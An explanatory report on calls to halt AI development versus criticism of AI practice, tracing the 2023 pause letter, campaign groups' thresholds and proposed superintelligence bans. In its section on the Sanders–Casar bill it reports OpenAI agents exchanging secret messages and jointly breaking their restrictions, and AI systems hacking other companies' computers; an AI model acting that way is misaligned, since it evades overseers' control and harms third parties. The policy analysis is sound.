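# Calls to stop AI development and criticism of how AI is being done: telling them apart and judging the case for each

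## The two kinds of objection and how the dispute began

Objections to artificial intelligence come in two broad kinds. Some people demand a stop to development, for example of all AI systems above a certain power or of a certain type. Others object to how companies now build, sell and use AI. They complain that companies train models on other people's work without permission, or that the models repeat the prejudices in their training data. Companies could in principle address these complaints by changing what they do.

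In this report, a *halt demand* is a demand that nobody develop some class of AI systems, either temporarily or permanently. A *practice criticism* is an objection to how people now build, sell or use AI, one that changes in that practice could in principle resolve. The two are easy to confuse because both sound like alarm about AI and one person can hold both. The difference became a public dispute in the last days of March 2023, over an open letter which, according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023), divided AI's critics from one another as well as from the industry's boosters.

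### The letter

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, released about two weeks earlier, was then OpenAI's newest language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award for computer science, signed the letter. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

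The institute was concerned about the speed and direction of the work. It wrote that laboratories had entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or create nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, and whether anyone should risk losing control of civilisation. It said that unelected technology executives should not settle such questions, and that developers should build powerful AI only once there was good reason to be confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable.

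The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, governments should impose it. During those months the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, independently audited and strict enough that any system that met them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter's main demand was the halt, but the institute also asked for reforms to practice that did not depend on one: new regulators, watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, a system of audits, and liability for harm that AI causes.

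By the Future of Life Institute's account, the pause it called for would have stopped rather little of AI. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it sought no ban on AI research as a whole or on systems already on the market, and that its demand concerned a very small number of companies. Its precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) out of concern for safety, and the conference let scientists and officials prohibit some experiments and draw up rules under which others could go ahead. The institute thus saw the pause as a temporary measure that would end with better rules in place.

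### The reply

The institute cited a dozen pieces of research to support its claim that AI can pose profound risks. In one of them, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) had asked whether language models could be too big. They pointed to the energy that training consumes and to datasets too large for anyone to document. They also warned that people read meaning into fluent text where there is none. The "parrot" of the title is a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them.

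These researchers did not like being associated with the letter. DAIR (2023), a research institute that works on AI ethics, published their response on 31 March. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* names the four as Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who appears in the byline of the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". They date the letter's publication to 28 March, three days before their response, but the letter itself is dated 22 March.

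They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. They listed the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft" for the profit of a few companies, the concentration of power in a few hands, and the spread of synthetic media, which in their view reproduces existing oppression and damages the supply of information. They complained that the letter addressed none of these harms and drew attention away from them by talking about "powerful digital minds." They argued that this language also misplaced responsibility, because the people who build a system should answer for what it does.

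The four asked for regulation. They wanted people to always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media. They wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for what their products put out, which comes close to the liability that the institute had also requested. They also wanted the people most affected by AI, such as artists, gig workers and migrants who face automated border controls, to have a say. They did not ask anyone to stop training large models, but they disliked the race to build bigger ones. They described it as a set of decisions driven by the profit motive, and wanted the law to shape those decisions.

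Despite the tone of their exchange, the two sides agreed on several points. Both wanted watermarks, and both said technology executives should not decide such matters alone. The four added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not decide them either. In its answers to questions, the Future of Life Institute accepted that existing AI caused serious harms, including discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and mentioned its support for the European Union's AI Act. The two sides disagreed mainly over whether the next, more powerful systems would be dangerous enough to justify stopping work on them, a danger the four thought imaginary.

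The people who signed the letter did not necessarily share the institute's reasons. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had much hope when they signed that a pause would happen, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. They worried about many of the same things as the letter's critics, including misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and the environment. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The study was coursework by two MIT students and was not peer reviewed, and only about a quarter of the people they approached took part, so we can't use it to judge how common each view was among the signatories. It does show that people can sign a call to stop AI development for reasons that sound like criticism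 of how AI is being done.

No six-month pause followed. Companies went on to train larger models, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

### The terms of a demand

The *scope* of a halt demand is the set of systems or activities it would stop. The letter's scope was any system "more powerful than GPT-4", and Mitchell objected, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what this meant. The complaint is fair, since there was no agreed scale of power. The institute proposed using *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Lawmakers who want a threshold often set it in FLOP because a developer can estimate the figure from the number of chips and how long they will run.

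Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a system can do, though, and probably a worse one now than in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that improvements increasingly come from work done after the first and largest stage of training, and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. More compute in that first stage still helps, but two models trained with the same amount may differ a good deal in ability, and a limit on training compute would treat them alike.

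A *release condition* is what must be true for a halt to end. A *pause* is a halt that its advocates mean to be temporary, with a fixed length or a release condition, while a *permanent ban* has no release condition. The letter is hard to classify even with these definitions, because it asked for a pause of "at least" six months and set no maximum. The pause might have lasted for years if developers first had to be confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. If it was to end after six months regardless, the safety rules might not have been ready. The Future of Life Institute conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months, but did not say whether training should wait for them.

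*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and the differences matter when someone wants to stop AGI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines it as a potential future system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute spoke of systems "competitive with humanity's best" at almost any task, which is a much higher bar if "human performance" in the report's definition means that of ordinary people. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The signatories of a 2025 public statement wanted to prohibit it. Both terms imply breadth, so a program that beats every human player at chess but can do nothing else is neither AGI nor superintelligence.

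*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. Discussions of it usually concern AI more capable than today's, but existing AI may also contribute to it. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher who was cited in the letter and objected to it, had argued that existing AI could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. She told Reuters that AI does not need human-level intelligence to make such dangers worse. She was therefore not dismissing the risk of extinction when she criticized the letter.

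### Three contrasts that people run together

Hardly anyone in the exchange of March 2023 wanted to stop the development of all AI because they thought AI was wrong in itself, and hardly anyone objected only to how companies were deploying certain systems at the time. Dividing people into those two camps combines three separate contrasts, and where a person stands on one does not determine where they stand on the others.

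Bengio and colleagues define deploying a system as putting it into operational use and making it available to users. Development comes before that and includes collecting data and training. In the same week as the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models. That was not a halt demand in the sense defined above, because a company could have obeyed such an order and still trained as many models as it liked. The pause was a halt demand, because it would have stopped the training of stronger systems, even though GPT-4 would have stayed on sale. Practice critics also object to how systems are developed, as well as how they are deployed. Much of what Bender and colleagues objected to in 2021 happens before a model has any users, and they recommended, among other things, that researchers collect no more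 data than they can properly document.

A call to halt some AI is also different from a call to halt all of it. Two years after she helped write the reply, Mitchell made a halt demand of her own. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should build systems able to write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, because such systems could override human control. They accept semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, as a better balance of risk and benefit. Mitchell could consistently reject one halt and demand another because the two covered different systems. Opponents of a halt can also overlook this difference in scope. In Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), one writer argued that preventing the development of AI would halt technological progress, because nearly every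 industry now relies on it. That is a serious objection to a ban on all AI, but it has very little force against a limit on training runs larger than GPT-4's, because farms and biotechnology firms could have kept the AI they had.

The remaining contrast is between objecting to an activity in itself and objecting to how people now do it. Suppose two illustrators object to a program that generates pictures. The first objects because the company copied her work without asking or paying. The second thinks that no machine should take over the making of art, however the company got its training data. A licence and a fee would satisfy the first illustrator but not the second. The second illustrator has an *in-principle objection*, which is an objection to a feature that the activity cannot lack, so no reform would answer it. The first has a *contingent objection*, which is an objection to a feature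 that the activity has now but could do without.

In its 2023 letter, the institute called for a halt to training because nobody could yet show that the systems were safe, and it looked forward to a "flourishing future with AI" once somebody could. Its main objection was therefore contingent, though one might expect halt demands to rest on in-principle objections and practice criticism to rest on contingent ones.

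The wording of a demand is only a starting point. A reader first needs to know what would stop, who would have to stop it, and until when. They also need to know the reason for the demand, which a short public statement may leave out and which may differ among signatories. They can then check whether the harm is real or likely, and whether the activity the advocate blames causes it. Even if the reason is sound, the remedy may not fit it. Companies may well have taken artists' work without permission, but that would not justify stopping a model trained only on licensed pictures. Likewise, a watermark on a system's output will not help if the danger is that nobody can control the system.

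## What the campaign groups want stopped

"Stop AI" and "Pause AI" fit on a placard, but an official who wanted to obey either slogan would not know where to begin. Five questions bring out what a halt demand would involve:

- Which systems would stop? Campaigners have chosen everything from one hypothetical kind of machine to nearly all neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI.
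- By what threshold could anyone tell whether a particular system falls within that scope? Some groups give a number, such as an amount of training compute. Others describe what the system would be able to do.
- Whom would the halt bind? It might be a few companies, a city, a country or the whole world.
- How long would it last?
- What would have to be true for it to end?

The scope of a ban and the threshold at which it applies are separate questions. Two people can agree that nobody should build superintelligence and still disagree about whether a company's next training run might produce it.

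### The groups and their texts

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI, a network of local organisations, in 2023, inspired by the Future of Life Institute's letter of that March. Stop AI followed in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports PauseAI's claim that Stop AI's founders split off because PauseAI would not let them break the law in protest. In November 2025 Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague, and that it had warned the authorities and the AI companies about him.

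ControlAI, which also dates from 2023, tries to persuade legislators and holds no demonstrations. Since mid-2025, it has briefed more than 100 members of the US Congress and their staff. Stop the AI Race is the newest group. Its founder, Michaël Trazzi, has organised four protests in San Francisco since March 2026.

The Future of Life Institute made a second, much shorter appeal in October 2025. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) gives the text, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold. The institute's website dates this press release to March 2026, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the statement on 22 October 2025. Yoshua Bengio signed again, alongside people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon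 and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

Some of these demands have changed, so the version matters. PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and people still quote that wording. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had dropped GPT-4 and wrote of "the most powerful general AI systems". A version from April, PauseAI (2026), gives countries new powers to block a system they object to. The fullest account of Stop AI's demands is a long proposal it was circulating in September 2025. Stop the AI Race has asked for something different at nearly every recent march, so it has three rows in the table below.

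| Group | Which systems | Threshold | Who must comply | How long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | AGI, and all general-purpose models, including existing ones | GPT-4's abilities, or 10²⁵ FLOP; later 10¹² FLOP for any neural network | AI companies, under government orders, in the US first | For good | Nothing |
| PauseAI | The most powerful general AI systems; narrow AI is exempt | More than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or an expected score above 86% on a test called MMLU | All countries, by treaty | No fixed length | Knowing how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
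| ControlAI | Superintelligent AI; in its UK bill, precursors too | In the bill, the ability to damage national security by defeating human authorities | UK developers under the bill; all countries under a treaty | No end date | No condition given |
| Stop the AI Race, July 2026 | New frontier models | Greater power than existing models; no figure | Every major AI company, if all the others stop too | No answer | No answer |
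| Stop the AI Race, September 2026 | Increasingly powerful AI | No figure | Developers in San Francisco, then all countries by treaty | No fixed length | Stronger safeguards and international rules |
| Stop the AI Race, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Greater cognitive ability than humans | The US and China, by treaty | No answer | No answer |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Ability to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | No answer | No fixed length | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |

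### What the thresholds would catch

The October 2025 statement is narrow and would not have required anyone to withdraw a product. The commentary *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* says the signatories were not asking anyone to stop building ordinary AI or using it for a wide variety of purposes.

This kind of definition is hard to use in a prohibition on development, which has to apply before a developer has a finished system and can test whether it outperforms everyone. The commentary therefore applies the prohibition to anything that "might plausibly be a superintelligence". That reading is sensible, but it makes the scope wider and less clear, because more training runs might plausibly produce a superintelligence as the starting models become stronger.

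ControlAI has tried to write a similar aim into law by drafting the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament in September 2026. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill covers systems that could seriously damage the country's security through their capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This definition depends on the damage a system could do, not on its range of abilities. On its wording, a program that could only break into government computers might qualify if it were good enough at it, while a system that outdid every human scientist might not if it had no means of getting past the authorities. The bill also provides for monitoring and curtailing precursors to such systems, so its restrictions would apply before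 anyone had built one.

ControlAI asks different politicians for different things. Its supporters in the Canadian parliament back its *Campaign Statement*, which urges Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. The statement backed by more than 100 UK lawmakers also warned that such systems would compromise national and global security. But as quoted in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, it called on the government for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which a lawmaker could sign without wanting any kind of halt. In both countries, ControlAI targets only the most advanced AI. The British text praises specialised AI for advancing science and medicine, and a version for Germany grants that "many AI systems are benign".

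PauseAI sets three numerical limits, and the pause would cover a model that exceeds any one of them. A model's parameters are the internal values that training adjusts, and their number is a measure of its size. MMLU is a multiple-choice examination covering 57 subjects, from law to physics. OpenAI reported a score of 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023, so when PauseAI replaced "more powerful than GPT-4" with 86 per cent, it left the limit roughly where it was. Companies passed that level long ago, so the pause would bar anyone from training a new model that only matched those now on sale, as well as a better one. Better methods let developers reach the same score with less computing, so the MMLU limit covers smaller models every year, while the other two limits stay where they are.

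PauseAI would also regulate systems well below those limits. It wants an international agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve every training run above "a certain size", and gives a billion parameters as an example. That is a thousandth of the size at which the pause would begin, and small by current standards. The pause would not cover single-purpose systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

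For the longer term, PauseAI wants governments to consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and the development of faster chips. It argues that training keeps getting cheaper, so a potentially superintelligent model might one day cost a few thousand dollars to train, and inspectors could not then find everyone doing it. If so, the pause would get harder to enforce the longer it lasted. But these proposals would also extend the halt from a small number of training runs to parts of computer science and the chip industry, which someone who supports the pause may well not have considered.

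### Stop AI's compute cap

Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban AGI, which it describes as AI more intelligent and more economically productive than any one person across all domains. Its practical demands also cover less capable AI. It wants governments to shut down all work on "general-purpose" models, by which it means any model at least as capable as GPT-4, and to destroy the existing ones. It argues that models able to learn tasks nobody programmed them for could in principle come to automate AI research, improve themselves, and quickly become far more intelligent than humans. Companies that only build such models would have to disband, and Stop AI states in a shorter text that this includes OpenAI.

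To make the ban enforceable, Stop AI proposes two caps on training compute. Governments would first destroy every neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵, so GPT-4 and the many larger models that came after it would be destroyed. Stop AI then argues, correctly, that better algorithms will let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed cap will become obsolete. As a precaution, it wants the cap for all neural networks set at 10¹² FLOP, which is ten trillion times lower.

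The lower figure seems to come from a confusion about units. Training compute is a total number of operations, measured in FLOP, while a computer's speed is the number of operations it performs each second, usually written as FLOPS or FLOP/s. Stop AI calls its cap of 10¹² FLOP "1 teraFLOP" and compares it to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 "with 80 teraFLOPs". But 80 teraFLOPS was Watson's speed. At that speed, Watson would have reached the cap in about an eightieth of a second.

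An early image classifier shows how low a total of 10¹² is. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet in 2012 to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and its success did much to turn the field towards neural networks. They trained it on about 1.2 million photographs and went through the set roughly 90 times, so the network processed some 1.1 × 10⁸ images. Classifying one image takes AlexNet about 1.4 × 10⁹ operations. Learning from it takes about three times as many, since the network must also work out how to adjust its parameters. That makes 4.3 × 10⁹ operations per image, and in total:

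1.1 × 10⁸ images × 4.3 × 10⁹ operations per image ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

AlexNet thus needed about 500,000 times as much compute as the cap allows, and GPT-4 needed about 20 trillion times as much. By the same arithmetic, even LeNet-5, a 1998 network that read handwritten digits, needed two or three times as much. A literal cap of 10¹² FLOP would rule out nearly every neural network now in use, including those that recognise speech, translate text, unlock phones by face and look for tumours in scans. It would leave only very small networks and AI that does not use neural networks.

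Stop AI may have meant the cap to limit computing speed rather than total compute. At full efficiency, a machine that performs 10¹² operations a second could train AlexNet in about six days but would need more than 600,000 years to train GPT-4. A speed limit would therefore fit the cap's stated purpose of leaving room for some "domain-specific AI tools" while keeping general-purpose models far out of reach. It would need further rules, because a company could link thousands of slow machines together. However, the proposal plainly refers to the amount of compute used in training.

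Stop AI asks itself whether it wants to ban all AI and answers, "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." This is consistent with the cap, which would still allow programs that follow hand-written rules. But most readers would suppose that the AI in their phone or their hospital would remain legal, and under the literal cap it would not. Stop AI does seem to have had some sense of how much the cap would ban, since it says that governments should phase out the networks above the lower cap slowly "to prevent infrastructure collapse". It adds that collapse would still be better than extinction.

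A mistake about units does not refute the case for banning AGI, and Stop AI could correct the figure without changing its aims. But anyone deciding whether to support the proposal as written should know that its two caps would have very different effects. The higher cap would remove the large general-purpose models and leave most specialised AI in place, while the lower one would undo almost everything the field has built on neural networks since the 1990s. The proposal also lists present harms to ban, and some of those bans would affect specialised tools even without the caps.

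### Who would have to stop

Most of these campaigners think a halt in one place achieves little if everyone else carries on. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who joined the San Francisco protest on 14 November 2026, told AFP that OpenAI gains a lead if only Anthropic slows down, and China gains one if only the United States slows down (reported by the Greek news site Enikos).

PauseAI says that individual countries can and should pause now, above all the United States or even California by itself, because nearly all the leading companies are there. Yet it also says that nobody can expect a country or company to give up its competitive advantage for long, and that only a global pause will do. In 2024 it wanted every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty. By February 2025 it thought ordinary treaty-making was too slow, and asked for a new process that included the United States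 and China and that no single country could veto. It still wanted "buy-in from all countries", but did not explain how a treaty would bind a country that refused.

Stop AI aims to win in the United States first and then turn to China and Russia. It trusts that people there also do not want to be killed by AGI, and it promises to help them resist their governments peacefully if those governments will not listen. This is more a hope than a plan, as the group partly admits when it says that success is not guaranteed.

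Stop the AI Race asks each company to pause only if the others do, so none can object that its rivals would overtake it. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) said that protesters at the first march, on 21 March 2026, would ask the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI whether they would stop developing new frontier models (the most capable of their time) if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. In July the marchers asked company heads to commit publicly to such a pause. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he joined the July march because the demand was precise and could conceivably be met, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. PauseAI's British branch made nearly the same request at a march in London on 28 February, which drew more than 300 people according to PauseAI (2026). It asked company heads to support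 a pause in principle, on condition that everyone else paused at the same time and that independent auditors monitored each company and country.

These promises would not stop anything by themselves. Suppose four company heads each promise to pause if the other three do. If none of them pauses, they have all kept their word, because the condition was never met. Somebody would still have to set a date and check that all four had stopped.

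Anthropic has come close to making the promise. In a post that Sloan quotes, the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company, wrote that if developers could verify one another's pauses, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Trazzi replies that expecting to do something is not committing to do it. He is right about the wording, but the lack of a way to verify pauses is probably the larger obstacle.

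The group changed its demand in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had just called for government to help set the pace of frontier AI, and in Trazzi's view the federal government had not responded. So on 17 September his marchers asked the mayor of San Francisco and its Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that the organisers also wanted a global treaty. The city measure lacks what made the July demand attractive, because it would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not their competitors elsewhere. Even those two might not have to stop training, since a model's developers can work in one city while the data centre that trains it is in another state.

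### How the halts would end

A group's choice of the word "ban" or "pause" is a poor guide to how long the halt would last. Bloomberg's headline called the October 2025 appeal a ban, and the signatories called for a prohibition. But they also set conditions for lifting it, so this report counts it as a pause. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. He is right that it is not a permanent ban, but a halt that might last for decades does seem to be a moratorium.

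The halt would end only if there were both a broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether these conditions are met. Scientific consensus and public buy-in might exist in one country but not in another. If no institution has the authority to declare the conditions met, the halt could continue indefinitely without anyone having chosen that.

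Some signatories may not expect the prohibition to end. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If so, the first condition for ending the prohibition could never be met. Bengio, in a comment that Hardin published with the statement, spoke instead of what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Both men could sign the statement because it left open whether its conditions would ever be met.

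PauseAI wants the pause to last until people know how to build powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. It accepts that the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend, may have no solution, and says that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems". Under the version of April 2026, a large enough coalition of opposing countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it was safe, for example because they disliked the values its makers had given it. PauseAI thus requires consent as well as safety, as the October 2025 signatories did.

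Stop AI sets no condition for lifting its ban, because it holds that no experiment could show that AGI would stay safe forever. It also wants a new US federal agency to protect people from AI, and says the "most important" requirement for the agency's members is that they believe nobody can solve the problem of controlling AGI. An official who came to think otherwise would no longer be qualified to serve, so the ban could remain even if the evidence stopped supporting it. A supporter who thinks the danger is grave but wants to leave open whether AGI can be controlled has a good reason to prefer PauseAI's proposal.

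It is harder to tell whether ControlAI wants a permanent ban. In its Canadian statement, it asks for a prohibition without giving a date or condition for lifting it, so read literally, the ban would be permanent. But few laws specify how they will end, because a later parliament can repeal them. When Sobel introduced the British bill, he argued that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. His argument depends on current knowledge, so it would no longer hold if somebody found out how.

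### The marches of November 2026

On 14 November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco for the fourth Stop the AI Race protest of the year. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that they wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet in Shenzhen the following Thursday, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. The group had called simultaneous rallies in about twenty cities, including Paris, where about a hundred people came.

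In July the marchers had wanted companies to promise to stop developing stronger frontier models, and had not mentioned superintelligence as a separate category. In November they wanted two governments to ban superintelligence by treaty. Depending on where the treaty set the limit, developers might have been able to keep making stronger models for some time. But a treaty would bind companies in a way that a promise by their chief executives does not. It is therefore unclear whether the November demand was stricter or looser, and someone who supported the group in July could reasonably have had doubts in November.

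Pause AI UK also marched through London that month. Hundreds of people took part, according to Yeni Şafak, and the organisers asked for a pause in the development of advanced AI and for tighter regulation. The marchers who spoke to reporters were worried about extinction and loss of control. One of them, a 33-year-old who gave his name as Chris, wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems until people could do it safely. He thought AI's threat to computer security was important, but a separate problem and not the reason for the halt. His answer is more specific than many slogans because it covers what should stop, when, and under what condition it could resume. It leaves open how large a system would have to be, and whether Britain should stop if others did not.

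Other protests that autumn made even vaguer demands. In October, demonstrators outside OpenAI joined a nationwide action called "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes their aim as a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation by Congress. A freeze on rapid development might mean stopping all development or only slowing it down.

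At another San Francisco rally, outside Anthropic's offices, protesters carried signs reading "Ban RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems upgrade their own intelligence without human intervention. Banning this way of developing AI would leave companies free to build very powerful systems by other means. The crowd's chant, recorded in Africanews' *US* (2026), was also about how AI is developed: "ASI is not a race, build it at a human pace." ASI is artificial superintelligence, which marchers in the same city had asked two presidents that month to ban.

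## What proposed laws, treaties and slowdown plans would stop

A legislator who wants to send people to prison has to define the offence, whereas protesters can change their demands from month to month. In September 2026, members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament each proposed to ban superintelligence, amid growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Other people share that fear but want to slow development, not stop it.

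### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it three weeks later. The bill would permanently ban anyone in the United States from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI in general until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules.

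Sanders justified the bill mainly by pointing to recent accidents. In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he described a July incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) got onto the internet, exchanged secret messages and together broke the restrictions on them. He also quoted promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely and safeguards were missing. Sanders thinks that point has come and that the pause would only hold the companies to their promises.

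Sanders and Casar's bill counts a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they published with the announcement, a system meets the first if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it so that they do. It meets the second if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government.

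The ability test would in effect have banned AGI, which the sponsors called superintelligence. It might also have covered Astra, a model OpenAI released on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra arguably met the sponsors' definition of superintelligence, and their proposed agency would have had to supervise its destruction.

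The sponsors then narrowed the definition. Their 23 September press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text of the bill also requires a system to beat human performance. AI that merely matches people no longer meets the ability test. For the power test, the release mentions overthrowing the government but no longer mentions undermining it, something a good propaganda program could arguably do. Critics who say the bill bans AI that is only as good as a person are describing an earlier version that the sponsors never introduced.

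The new wording still doesn't make clear which humans a system has to exceed. Today's models may already be fairly close to the threshold if it means average adults, since they do better than most people on many written examinations, but they are much further from it if it means the best specialists in each field. In a post that Axios quotes, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". A machine fits that description only if it is both smarter than everyone and beyond control, whereas under the bill either great ability or great power is enough, so someone who agrees with the post might well think that the bill bans too much.

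### The ban on precursors

Another clause in the bill is more likely to cover existing systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, also lists the ability to evade shutdown, carry out unauthorised cyberattacks and improve itself recursively.

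By the sponsors' own account, some existing systems have these characteristics. Their September announcement says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' computers. Even more systems can deceive, since almost any chatbot will write a plausible lie for a story if a user asks. A court would probably look for a narrower meaning, but a company's lawyers could not count on that.

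How drastic this clause is depends on what a company may do once someone finds a precursor. Both press releases say the new department would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities". If a company could retrain its model to remove the dangerous capability and keep selling it, the clause would work much like an ordinary safety rule, and a practice critic could support it without wanting any halt. If a company had to scrap any model that showed one of the characteristics, the clause would ban far more AI than the definition of superintelligence does. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the clause only as a restriction on certain systems with dangerous capabilities, and says the department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. The power to order modifications suggests that at least some systems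 could survive in an altered form.

The vagueness matters more because the penalties are severe. Company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and so could individuals who work for no company. Other employees could be barred from working in the industry for ten years, and a company could lose its authorisation and assets. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known and serious risk, so a prosecutor would not have to show that a manager intended to build superintelligence. A cautious company that could not tell where the legal limit was would probably stop well short of it.

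### The pause and its end

The pause has a clearer scope than the ban. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, and the head of the new department would adjust that figure every year. Because integer (whole-number) operations count too, developers couldn't avoid the limit by switching away from floating-point arithmetic.

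PauseAI and Stop AI also use 10²⁵, and the European Union's AI Act uses it to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Stop AI wants governments to destroy models above this threshold, while the AI Act gives their developers extra duties. Under the pause Sanders and Casar propose, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples), or deploy one that was not yet on the market.

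Released models could apparently stay in use. Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But a ban on modification, taken literally, would also stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault. The bill would need an exception for repairs, or the pause might leave some of the systems people already use less safe than they could be.

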